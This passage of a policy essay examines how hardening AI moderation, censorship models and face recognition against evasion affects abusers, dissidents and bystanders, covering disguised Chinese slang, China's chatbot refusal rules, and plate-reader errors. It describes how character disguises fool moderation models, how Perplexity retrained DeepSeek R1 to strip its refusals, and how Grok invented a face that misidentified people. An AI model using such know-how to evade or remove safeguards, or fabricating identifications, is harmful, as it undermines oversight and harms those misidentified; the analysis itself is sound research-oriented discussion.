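Newer work suggests why pinyin can help. In some examples from *Phun-Bench* (2026), reasoning models first worked out how a disguised word sounds and then looked for the intended word. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) found that models translated coded slang better when they recognised the sound-alike, and that disguises based on a character's appearance were the hardest.

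In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such visual disguises on 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers split characters into their parts or replaced the parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people recovered the original character 99% of the time. The disguises raised the share of harmful posts the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other posts they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. Warning a model that the text might contain disguises helped only slightly.

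### Moderation and censorship in the same sentence

Xiao and colleagues write that Chinese is especially affected by these disguises because of "intensive lexicon-based censorship", meaning the blocking of listed words, and that people use sound-alikes and emoji to hide insults or get round the censors. Yet they treat defeating the disguises simply as progress towards "safer and more respectful digital environments". In their ethics statement, they write that the work is not meant "to facilitate censorship or suppress free speech". The only misuse they describe there is that people might study the work to improve their evasion.

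Adding pinyin to a prompt helps a model recover a disguised word, whether the word is an insult or the name of a banned protest. A censor would still need its own list of forbidden subjects, but censors already have one.

Guo and colleagues also don't clearly separate evading moderation from evading censorship. In their introduction, they cite "Algorithmically bypassing censorship on Sina Weibo" to show that near sound-alikes are the most common "evasion tactic", and they use this evidence about evading a censor as part of their case for better moderation.

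### Should platforms harden their moderation?

The people whom moderation harms can also be the people who most need it. Isabella told Pinch and colleagues that she regularly received rape and death threats. Another educator, Clara, said someone had told her to walk in front of a bus when she spoke about hatred of Asian people. The platforms often left such messages up while penalising the educators' own posts. If a platform can't detect disguised insults, people can drive women and minorities off it by altering a few characters in their abuse.

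However, Pinch and colleagues do not say that these threats were disguised. Hardening won't help if a platform ignores death threats in plain English. The RedNote comments are better evidence for hardening, because they show real people successfully hiding insults from capable models.

However, hardening a filter could take away a workaround from people who should never have needed one. If a platform teaches its filter that "seggs" means "sex" but keeps suppressing sex education, the educators will lose their audience. Platform rules have greatly affected sexual and LGBTQ+ expression, as well as posts by activists and by Black, Indigenous and other users of colour, according to Are, Cabbuag and colleagues (2025). A filter that recognises more disguised words would enforce the same rules more thoroughly.

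False flags also matter more than the scores suggest, because most posts are harmless. When Guo and colleagues added pinyin, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more of the 250 others. At those rates, if a platform had 10,000 disguised comments and 1% were offensive, adding pinyin would catch about six more offensive comments and wrongly flag about 119 more harmless ones. If half were offensive, as they might be under a post targeted by a mob, it would catch 320 more offensive comments and wrongly flag 60 more harmless ones. Three extra false flags are too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculation suggests that a platform should use a hardened filter first on replies to people under attack.

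Platforms could also reduce the need for disguise by explaining their rules. EFF, a US digital rights group, rejects the argument that platforms must keep their ranking criteria secret to stop spammers from exploiting them. It points out that security engineers prefer systems that work even when an adversary understands them. Publishing the rules would help some spammers, but it would also let sex educators know whether they can use the word "sex".

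On balance, the case for making filters detect disguised words is strong for threats and insults aimed at a person, but weak for whole subjects such as sex or eating disorders, where the same words may come from someone offering help. The case also depends on the filter classifying a post correctly once it has decoded the words.

### What could a dataset builder do differently?

A builder can label harm separately from disguise, so that a model doesn't learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. Xiao and colleagues disguised the harmless half of their sentences too. Guo and colleagues included 250 harmless comments with real disguises, such as a pun in which "I don't understand" becomes "I don't Miss Li". Wang and colleagues go further by adding a separate label for posts whose meaning is too unclear to judge, and they warn against blocking text because it looks unusual.

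Labelling harm is difficult, though. Two people independently checked all 980 of Wang and colleagues' examples. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing comments that might be unclear without context, but moderators have to decide about those too.

According to Guo and colleagues, the harmless comments in PCR-ToxiCN came mostly from wordplay and typing errors, so a model could score well on them and still remove posts by the educators, survivors and recovery groups who disguise their words on purpose. A builder could collect such posts with their writers' consent, label them as speech that should stay up, and report wrongful removals for each group.

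Disguised political criticism is the most awkward case to test. A test without it can't show whether a detector suppresses it, but a public collection of labelled examples would help a censor train a detector. Fillies and colleagues share their full data only with vetted researchers, for fear of helping people who spread misinformation. The builder of a test could similarly protect political speakers by keeping their posts private, running other people's detectors on them and publishing only the error rates.

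## What if the system's owner is a censor?

When a censor owns a system, making it harder to fool makes the censorship more effective. A platform that removes threats and a state that removes complaints about corrupt police can use the same language model with different instructions. The best-documented case is China, where language models screen what people post and chatbots decline to answer political questions.

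Chinese platforms long relied on lists of banned words and on people who read posts. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a "public opinion monitoring" industry that employs tens of thousands of people and struggles to keep up with the volume. Human readers catch hints that word lists miss, but they are slow. A language model catches many of the same hints much faster.

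### A leaked set of instructions

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a dataset of 133,000 texts collected for a language model to judge. A security researcher known as NetAskari had found it in an unsecured database on a server belonging to the Chinese company Baidu. Many organisations store data on Baidu's servers, so this doesn't implicate the company, and nobody has identified who built the dataset. The records list its purpose as "public opinion work", which usually means state censorship and propaganda, according to Michael Caster of the rights group Article 19.

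The builder instructed the model, in ordinary language, to decide whether a text concerns sensitive matters in politics, social life or the military, and to flag such texts immediately. Top-priority topics include pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes, which sometimes lead to protests in China. The model must also flag satire, including historical analogies used to make a point about "current political figures".

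One of the collected texts is an anecdote about how quickly power fades. It includes the Chinese idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes followers deserting a leader who has lost power. A censor can't filter this out with a word list, because blocking "tree" and "monkeys" would also remove posts about zoos.

Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, called the dataset "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders". The dataset is good evidence of what its builder wanted, but it doesn't show how well the system worked. TechCrunch gives no figures for the model's accuracy or for the number of posts removed as a result.

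### Why do better models catch more coded speech?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Some of that text explains the idiom about the monkeys, and some applies it to officials who have fallen from power. Learning this connection helps the model predict such passages, so training strengthens the connection. The developer may only have wanted a model that can explain poems and summarise the news, but a censor can use the same model to check whether a post mocks a leader.

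People's ordinary writing already contains coded speech, so a language model's developer doesn't have to add it to the training data, whereas a camera's developer has to add pictures of scarves. Many evasions will stop working even if the set of evasions to resist (Δ) in the training formula is empty. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had caught several Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts, as TechCrunch also reported. A developer can ban such uses in its rules, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that a censor has already downloaded.

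Models still miss much disguised wording, as the tests on Chinese insults showed. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a state represses dissent, the less dissent people write, and the fewer examples its models have to learn from. Censors could train on posts from foreign platforms, but people there write about politics differently. The data also has no precedent for new forms of protest, such as the blank sheets of paper people held up during protests against China's Covid restrictions.

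For these reasons, Law argues, software makes the first pass and human censors decide the ambiguous cases. He also suggests that Chinese people on Western platforms should write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples of coded speech there. His essay is openly hopeful, and its optimism is most justified for codes that are new or little known. A code that spreads widely enough to organise a protest leaves thousands of examples for training the next model.

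Better models can also reduce the number of human censors a platform needs. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, its model is unsure about 2% of them, and one person can judge 1,000 a day. The platform needs 200 censors. If a newer model is unsure about only 0.5%, the platform needs 50.

### Censorship as a product

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so even small companies need a way to censor. In *The party's AI* (2025), Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank founded by the Australian government, describe the market that has grown to meet this need.

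Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, uses a system called Tianyu to check text, images, audio and video on its own services, and also sells the system to other companies. Another Tencent system gives users risk scores and penalises repeat offenders more heavily. It can also check group chats and announcements in workplace software. Baidu sells one product that screens material automatically and another that helps people review difficult cases, including satire and coded speech. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the software. Clients can install Baidu's screening system on their own servers.

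These products also block pornography and abusive advertising, so a company might buy one for reasons unrelated to politics. Much of this account comes from the sellers' own descriptions, which may exaggerate how well the products work.

Job advertisements provide some independent evidence. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 from 2025 and found that employers still wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and a feel for what might become sensitive. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes and new slang so that engineers could improve it. This is hardening in the strict sense, because every coded phrase a reviewer catches can help the software catch it next time.

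### Languages the censors' models can't read

Commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to profit much from serving them. People who post in these languages have therefore had some protection from automated censorship without disguising their posts.

The state is now paying for the missing models. In 2023, the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. On its website, the laboratory describes its goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, analyse sentiment and issue early warnings. It also plans to analyse posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Ryan and colleagues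 present more evidence of funding, research and stated aims than of finished systems, though they say the government is already testing some.

Improving a model's Tibetan could help it translate a doctor's advice for a Tibetan patient, but it also helps the censor, who may soon have more use for it. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" that unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law.

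### How does a political limit become a test score?

China also controls what AI systems themselves write. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching them. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

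China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks and gives companies measurable targets. It took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The table shows its main tests.

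| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
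| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Companies must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". They must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and update the question banks every month.

A model can't pass by refusing everything about China, because the questions it must answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes. So the company has to build a model that can tell permitted questions from forbidden ones.

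A model could meet the 90% mark and still give many forbidden answers. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under "socialist core values", or 400 in all. If a bank of 2,000 held only this minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to half of those and pass if its other answers were all acceptable. The separate refusal test is stricter, since a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

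The standard also covers evasion by users. To prevent "adversarial attacks", companies must monitor what users enter, and they must suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the standard, questions how closely companies will follow such rules while rushing to release new models.

### What does "AI safety" mean?

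Ryan and colleagues argue that governments use the phrase "AI safety" for different aims. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of advanced systems to report their safety tests, as part of a policy that also aimed to protect civil rights. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by the risk they pose, including the risk to fundamental rights. President Trump's 2025 order called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In China, according to Ryan and colleagues, safety means that AI serves socialist values and the stability of the state. They concede that AI also harms rights in democracies, but say that the harm there usually results from neglect, whereas in China it is deliberate.

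Their strongest evidence is a set of test questions that a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute released in 2024 to accompany the standard. The questions classed as violations of socialist values include "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and one about how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law.

However, Ryan and colleagues go too far when they contrast this kind of safety with protecting users. Of the standard's 31 risks, eight fall under socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination, while others concern privacy, defamation and people's health. Companies must also let users opt out of having their input used for training, in no more than about four clicks. Even the socialist values category includes the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. Because the standard combines political limits with protections that most people would want,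 a company that improves its score may make its chatbot both safer for users and more censored.

### What do chatbots refuse to answer?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Origin | Share refused |
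|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models (2023 and 2025) | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

CEIAS and others give the Chinese range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM that predates the August 2023 rules. That could explain its low rate, but so could the model's academic origins.

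Some models also gave false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some of these errors may come from ordinary gaps in the models' knowledge. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but they may believe a false answer.

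Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the refusals. If Chinese training data were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

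A later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models requests that differed only in where the political activity took place. Chinese models refused much more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, however, and also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising.

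Such refusals can affect people with no interest in Chinese politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese-provider models on questions about company reports. They refused 18 of 23,736 times, mainly because a report named a Chinese leader. That is only 0.08%, but models from non-Chinese providers never refused.

Counting refusals misses the answers that repeat official positions. In a 2026 test of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language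 models* (2026) links this kind of difference to state media in the training data. A state can therefore influence a foreign model without giving its developer any orders.

### R1 1776

Developers can put political limits in a filter around a chatbot or in the model itself. A filter affects only people who use the developer's service, but limits learned in training are stored in the model's parameters, so they are present in every copy that people download. When Ryan and colleagues showed Chinese models politically sensitive photographs, some models refused to describe them even when an American company was running the model, which suggests that at least some of the censorship was in the parameters.

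Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also change them. In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes tests on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models as judges. The retrained model scored about the same as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

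Perplexity chose the examples and judged the answers itself, so its description of the model as "unbiased" needs independent support. It also reports no test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. But the similar scores suggest that a developer can remove political refusals without making a model less capable.

In purely technical terms, Perplexity tampered with a safeguard. DeepSeek had trained its model to refuse certain requests, and Perplexity changed the parameters so that it would comply. The same description would apply if the requests had been for help with a biological weapon.

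### Would permanent safeguards make censorship permanent?

Some researchers want to make refusals in open-weight models survive retraining. Their goal resembles the training formula for robustness:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{a\in A}\;R\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters that the developer releases, and *A* is the set of retraining methods that the model should withstand. The retrained model is *a*(θ), and *R* is the share of forbidden requests that it still refuses. The "min" is over retraining methods and gives the value of *R* after the one that damages refusals most. The "max" means that the developer looks for parameters that keep *R* high even in that case, and the model must also remain good at everything else.

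*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented an early method and applied it to dangerous knowledge about weapons and to refusals of harmful requests. Its conclusion gives "alignment with regulatory frameworks" as one reason for such work. China's framework includes the political limits in GB/T 45654-2025. The standard doesn't require refusals to survive retraining, but regulators could add a test for this. A company could then use its bank of forbidden questions to measure *R*. If the method worked, nobody could make another R1 1776 from that company's models at a reasonable cost.

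Defenders of permanent safeguards can reply that refusing to help with weapons differs in kind from refusing to state political facts. A weapon can kill people who had no say in its use, and someone who needs chemistry for honest work can usually manage without instructions for making weapons. Almost everyone, including most dissidents, therefore has reason to accept a refusal to provide them. Refusing to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 protects the Chinese government from its own citizens, who have good reason to want the answer. A developer could also make only the weapons refusals permanent and leave the rest open to change.

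This reply is convincing about facts, but harder to apply to requests for help. The Chinese models in the study by Liu and colleagues were especially likely to refuse help with organising people. A censor can say that this prevents disorder, much as another developer says that refusing help with a bomb prevents deaths. The cases differ because a peaceful demonstration isn't a harm that justifies a refusal, but that is a political judgement. The formula doesn't include it, since *R* counts whichever requests the developer has forbidden. The reply can therefore justify making some refusals permanent, but a censor can still use the same method to make others permanent.

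Permanent refusals might add little to censorship within China, because most people there probably use chatbots on services that companies run, where they can't change the parameters anyway. The refusals would mainly affect those who download Chinese models, many of them abroad. These people could often switch to a model from elsewhere, though this gets harder as more of the best open-weight models come from developers under political rules. But even one model that helps somebody build a biological weapon could do enormous damage, so research on permanent safeguards against such weapons seems worth pursuing, despite the risk that censors will copy it.

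Developers who use these methods could make abuse easier to detect by publishing the kinds of request their models will permanently refuse. Outsiders could then check whether the models still answer political questions. Pan and Xu have published their 145 questions, but they wrote them in June 2023 and recommend that other researchers update and expand them.

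## Can a system stop criminals and let dissidents through?

A camera cannot treat two people differently if it receives the same image of both. Suppose a robber and a protester both wear scarves, and robbers' scarves hide no more and no less of the face than protesters' scarves do. Then for any recogniser *f*,

$$P\big(f(X)\text{ gives the right name}\mid\text{robber}\big)=P\big(f(X)\text{ gives the right name}\mid\text{protester}\big)$$

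Here *X* is the image of the covered face, and the vertical bar means "given that the person is a". Hardening replaces *f* with a better recogniser, but the two sides stay equal. If the robber's chance of escaping recognition falls from 70% to 20%, so does the protester's.

Albert and colleagues made this point about the masked protester and the bank robber. The two cases are equivalent only if both groups evade in the same way and the system has only the image to work with. A designer can try to tell them apart by giving the system more information, but each way of doing so has a drawback.

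### What could tell them apart?

A system might be able to tell criminals from dissidents by their behaviour. Software like the "behaviour scanner" at Kottbusser Tor could look for people who loiter outside a jeweller's. But a thief can join a march, and the software would have to analyse what everyone in the street does as well as their faces.

A police force might also use location, by switching off the recognition of covered faces near a demonstration. This would protect the marchers, but also anyone who commits a crime among them. However, the police may themselves want to identify the marchers. In June 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged that the department had used face recognition on protesters and had identified people at protests in Oregon, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

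A watchlist limits the search to people the police are already looking for. Police in England and Wales use live cameras this way, and a document on the UK Parliament website says they must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match. The cameras still have to scan everybody, and they scanned 4.7 million faces in one year, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. An agency can also search beyond its list. NPR (2025) describes a government document about Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One part says that people who don't match a "hotlist" of targets "will not return any additional information", but another says that the app searches border-control photographs and can return a person's name, birth date and possible citizenship status.

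A warrant could let the police search for the face in one image of one crime, so that a judge reviews the act before anyone identifies the person. This takes time, and it protects dissidents only if the judge is independent and the law allows dissent. If organising a march is a crime, a court can issue a warrant to search for the organiser's face.

None of these methods reveals a motive. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agency could find out more about people. In its model, some people are targets, such as terrorists, and the rest are protected, but the agency can't see who is which. It can investigate one person at a time, through surveillance or a background check, until its budget runs out. The paper's algorithm starts with a known target and checks that person's contacts, then the contacts of any targets it finds. When it runs out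 of contacts, it ranks everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets. It adds random noise to this ranking so that the final list of targets reveals little about any protected person's contacts. On two large social networks, the algorithm found almost as many targets as a version without noise.

This guarantee limits what outsiders can learn from the results. The agency has everyone's contacts from the start, and it has to investigate some protected people to discover that they are harmless. Similarly, somebody would have to identify protesters before a camera could exempt them. In the model, the agency or the law also defines who counts as a target, so a government could include dissidents.

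### How many bystanders for each find?

Suppose a city's cameras record 10,000 people with covered faces, and the police want 20 of them for violence. The software can name anyone in the city from a good enough image. Hardening the software raises the share of covered faces it identifies from 30% to 80%. It then identifies 16 of the wanted people instead of 6, and 7,984 of the others instead of 2,994. The city has found 10 more wanted people and identified 4,990 more people it had no reason to look for. Hardening is worthwhile only if finding one more wanted person outweighs identifying 499 others.

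A more effective method of hardening would not improve this ratio:

$$\frac{\text{extra others identified}}{\text{extra wanted people found}}=\frac{(1-\pi)N(h_1-h_0)}{\pi N(h_1-h_0)}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

*N* is the number of covered faces, π (pi) is the base rate, or the share of those faces that belongs to wanted people, and *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the identification rates before and after hardening. The identification rates cancel out, leaving only π. The table keeps the same improvement, from 30% to 80%, and varies the number of wanted people.

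| Wanted people among 10,000 covered faces | Extra wanted people found | Extra others identified | Others per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,990 | 499 |
| 200 | 100 | 4,900 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A camera inside a closed warehouse at night might have a base rate like the one in the bottom row, while a camera over a shopping street in January would be nearer the top. Real base rates can be very low. According to Unicorn Riot's *ALPRs and Minneapolis’ Growing Discriminatory Surveillance Dragnet*, plate readers in Minneapolis identified about one in 2,600 of the cars they recorded over two months (0.039%) as stolen.

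The harm from a needless identification depends on what happens to the name afterwards. If the software deletes it within a second, 499 needless identifications may do little harm compared with the benefit of finding a murderer. But if the police keep a list of who attended a march, some people will stay at home next time, which is the chilling effect that privacy experts described to NPR.

Now suppose that the software compares each face only with photographs of the 20 people the police have warrants for, and that it wrongly matches one in every 1,000 other people, both before and after hardening. The hardened software still finds 10 more wanted people. About 10 innocent people get a false match either way, and everyone else remains anonymous. On these assumptions, the case for hardening is strong.

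But the result depends on who is on the list. If the police add 500 protest organisers, who are all in the crowd with their faces covered, the same hardening, without any change to the software, identifies 250 more organisers along with the 10 violent people.

Longer lists also produce more convincing mistakes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when police show a witness the result of a face search. They searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs for the stranger who looked most like a given suspect, and put that stranger in a line-up of six. Participants were more likely to pick the innocent stranger, and were more confident, when the collection was larger. The photographs showed only Black men, eight of whom served as suspects, so the size of the effect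 may differ for other groups. But a larger collection is more likely to contain a close lookalike whoever the suspect is.

### Who chooses the threshold?

Like a detector, a face recogniser has a threshold that somebody has to set, in this case for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Lowering it can defeat some disguises without retraining, but it also wrongly matches more strangers who resemble the person in the picture.

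Suppose *p* is the probability that a match is correct, *B* is the benefit of finding the right person and *C* is the harm of stopping the wrong one. Acting on the match is worthwhile if

$$pB>(1-p)C,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If one find matters as much as avoiding nine wrongful stops, the police should act on any match that is more than 10% likely to be right. If it matters only as much as avoiding one, they should require more than 50%. Tests of the software can help to estimate *p*, the chance that a match is right, but *B*, the benefit of a find, and *C*, the harm of a wrongful stop, are value judgements.

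*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that a 2024 review found that the software police used to search custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. A later study found that at some settings the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

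The forces had reason to complain. Some of the lost matches may have been correct, and by November 2025 the forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many innocent people they questioned. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

No British law sets the threshold for live cameras. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64, while Essex Police uses 55 on a different scale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

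### A match with part of a number plate

Plate readers involve similar choices. In June 2026, four police officers in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded the journalist Joel Feder and his wife in a car park. Flock's cameras had flagged the Range Rover he was reviewing, whose plate read 34 10 DTM. The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes* traces the error to California, where somebody had lost a different plate, 34 03 DTM. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department entered it in a national database as 34 DTM, without the two small digits in the middle. The officers let Feder go after an hour or more. (Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* says that police arrested him, but Feder describes only a stop.)

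Feder first thought the software had overlooked the small digits. Flock's chief communications officer, Josh Thomas, told him the software would have flagged the car even if those digits had been full size, because police want an alert when a camera reads any of the characters they have listed. Witnesses often remember only part of a plate. Taken literally, this rule would also catch a thief who had covered one character of a stolen plate, so it makes the system harder to evade and more likely to flag innocent drivers.

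Flock expects officers to compare the alert with the photograph, which in this case showed the 10. Plymouth's police chief said the officers had missed it and he might have missed it too. Flock could have marked the alert as a partial match, and Thomas called that suggestion "fair feedback". Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) describes how the same database entry led to a stop for another motoring journalist. Such stops can be dangerous. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing over plate readers, lists a case from August 2026 in which officers drew their guns on an innocent person after a Flock alert about a vehicle that should not have been in the system.

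In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the system sends no alert if it is unsure of even one character. Asked for the threshold, he said it mattered less than the result, and that officers doubted fewer than one alert in a million. That figure leaves out mistakes officers don't notice, and the officers in Plymouth noticed theirs only after stopping the car.

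Langley accepts that some settings involve a choice between values. He says police solve about a million crimes a year with Flock, and would solve 30% fewer of them if plate records were kept for 14 days instead of 30. He says elected officials should decide whether the shorter period is worth that loss. This is a good argument for publishing the alert threshold too, because a city council can't weigh a trade-off if it doesn't know the setting.

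### When the people in masks are officers

In 2025 and 2026, many US immigration officers covered their faces during arrests, and some of their critics used AI to identify them. Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, told Politico that a group of volunteers had publicly named at least 20 masked ICE officials. He said the group's experts could reveal a face if at least 35% of it was visible. This work is part of a wider campaign, the ICE List, which has published the names of more than 100 ICE employees.

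Here the officers are the ones evading identification, and software that identifies masked people more accurately helps those who want to hold the officers to account. A developer who left masks out of the training data to protect protesters would also make it harder to identify the masked officers who arrest them.

ICE replied that the masks "are for safety, not secrecy" and that publishing names endangers officers' lives. Officers do face violence. Court documents show that a car dragged one officer, Jonathan Ross, during a traffic stop in June 2025, though the incident doesn't show that anyone had identified him beforehand. In a Techdirt post, Cushing (2026) objects that ICE officers worked at airports without masks and that the department's figures for rising assaults lack context. An officer guarding an airport may attract less anger than one making an arrest, so the airport comparison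 is weaker than it looks. The safety argument also doesn't explain why a masked officer couldn't wear a visible badge number. The number would let people complain about him without learning where he lives.

The activists' method may also pick out the wrong person. ICE did not comment on whether Skinner's identifications were accurate. In *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers*, Techdirt doubts that anyone can reconstruct a face accurately from 35% of it, and says it wouldn't trust police with such a tool either.

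In January 2026, after a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent in a video still. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that the resulting picture spread along with the name Steve Grove. Angry messages reached at least two men of that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither was connected with the shooting, and news organisations identified the agent as Ross. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that such tools tend to invent facial details, so a picture can look clear but be useless for identifying anyone.

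Robustness to masks therefore does not always favor the same political side, but it tends to help the police more, because they have official photographs to search and the power to act on a match.

### Would a weaker system protect dissidents?

If hardening a system exposes protesters, its developer might deliberately leave it unable to identify people wearing scarves. In the invented example, this would spare 4,990 people from identification without the developer needing to know which of them were protesters.

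One reply is that skilled criminals would exploit the weakness better than protesters. Suppose the unhardened cameras identify only 10% of the wanted people but still 30% of everyone else. They would identify 2 wanted people and 2,994 others, or 1,497 others for each wanted person, compared with 499 for the hardened cameras. The unhardened system would do less harm in total, but more for each wanted person it identifies.

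Victims also lose when a system fails. Langley cites the unsolved murder of a woman in an Atlanta park five years ago, near cameras that weren't working. Nobody can know whether working cameras would have led police to the killer, but anyone who favors deliberately weak systems has to accept that some cases like this will go unsolved.

Another reply is that a weak system may name the wrong person when it fails to recognise the right one. Suppose a woman's bare face scores 0.80 against her own photograph and 0.45 against that of the stranger who looks most like her. A scarf and a blurred image lower her own score to 0.40 but leave the stranger's at 0.45. The police will then get the stranger's name if they take the best match, or no name if they require a score of at least 0.60.

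Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, measured this effect in software that returned the best match. The software made no mistakes with clear photographs of white men and women. When the researchers digitally added sunglasses to the women's photographs, one recogniser named the wrong person 0.5% of the time. When they also blurred the images, the rate rose to 4.5%, compared with 1.6% for men with both changes. In newly trained models, raising the share of training pictures with sunglasses from zero to 23% cut wrong identifications of women in sunglasses by 43% and eliminated them for men. Training a system to recognise people in sunglasses can therefore protect innocent lookalikes, but it also exposes the people wearing the sunglasses.

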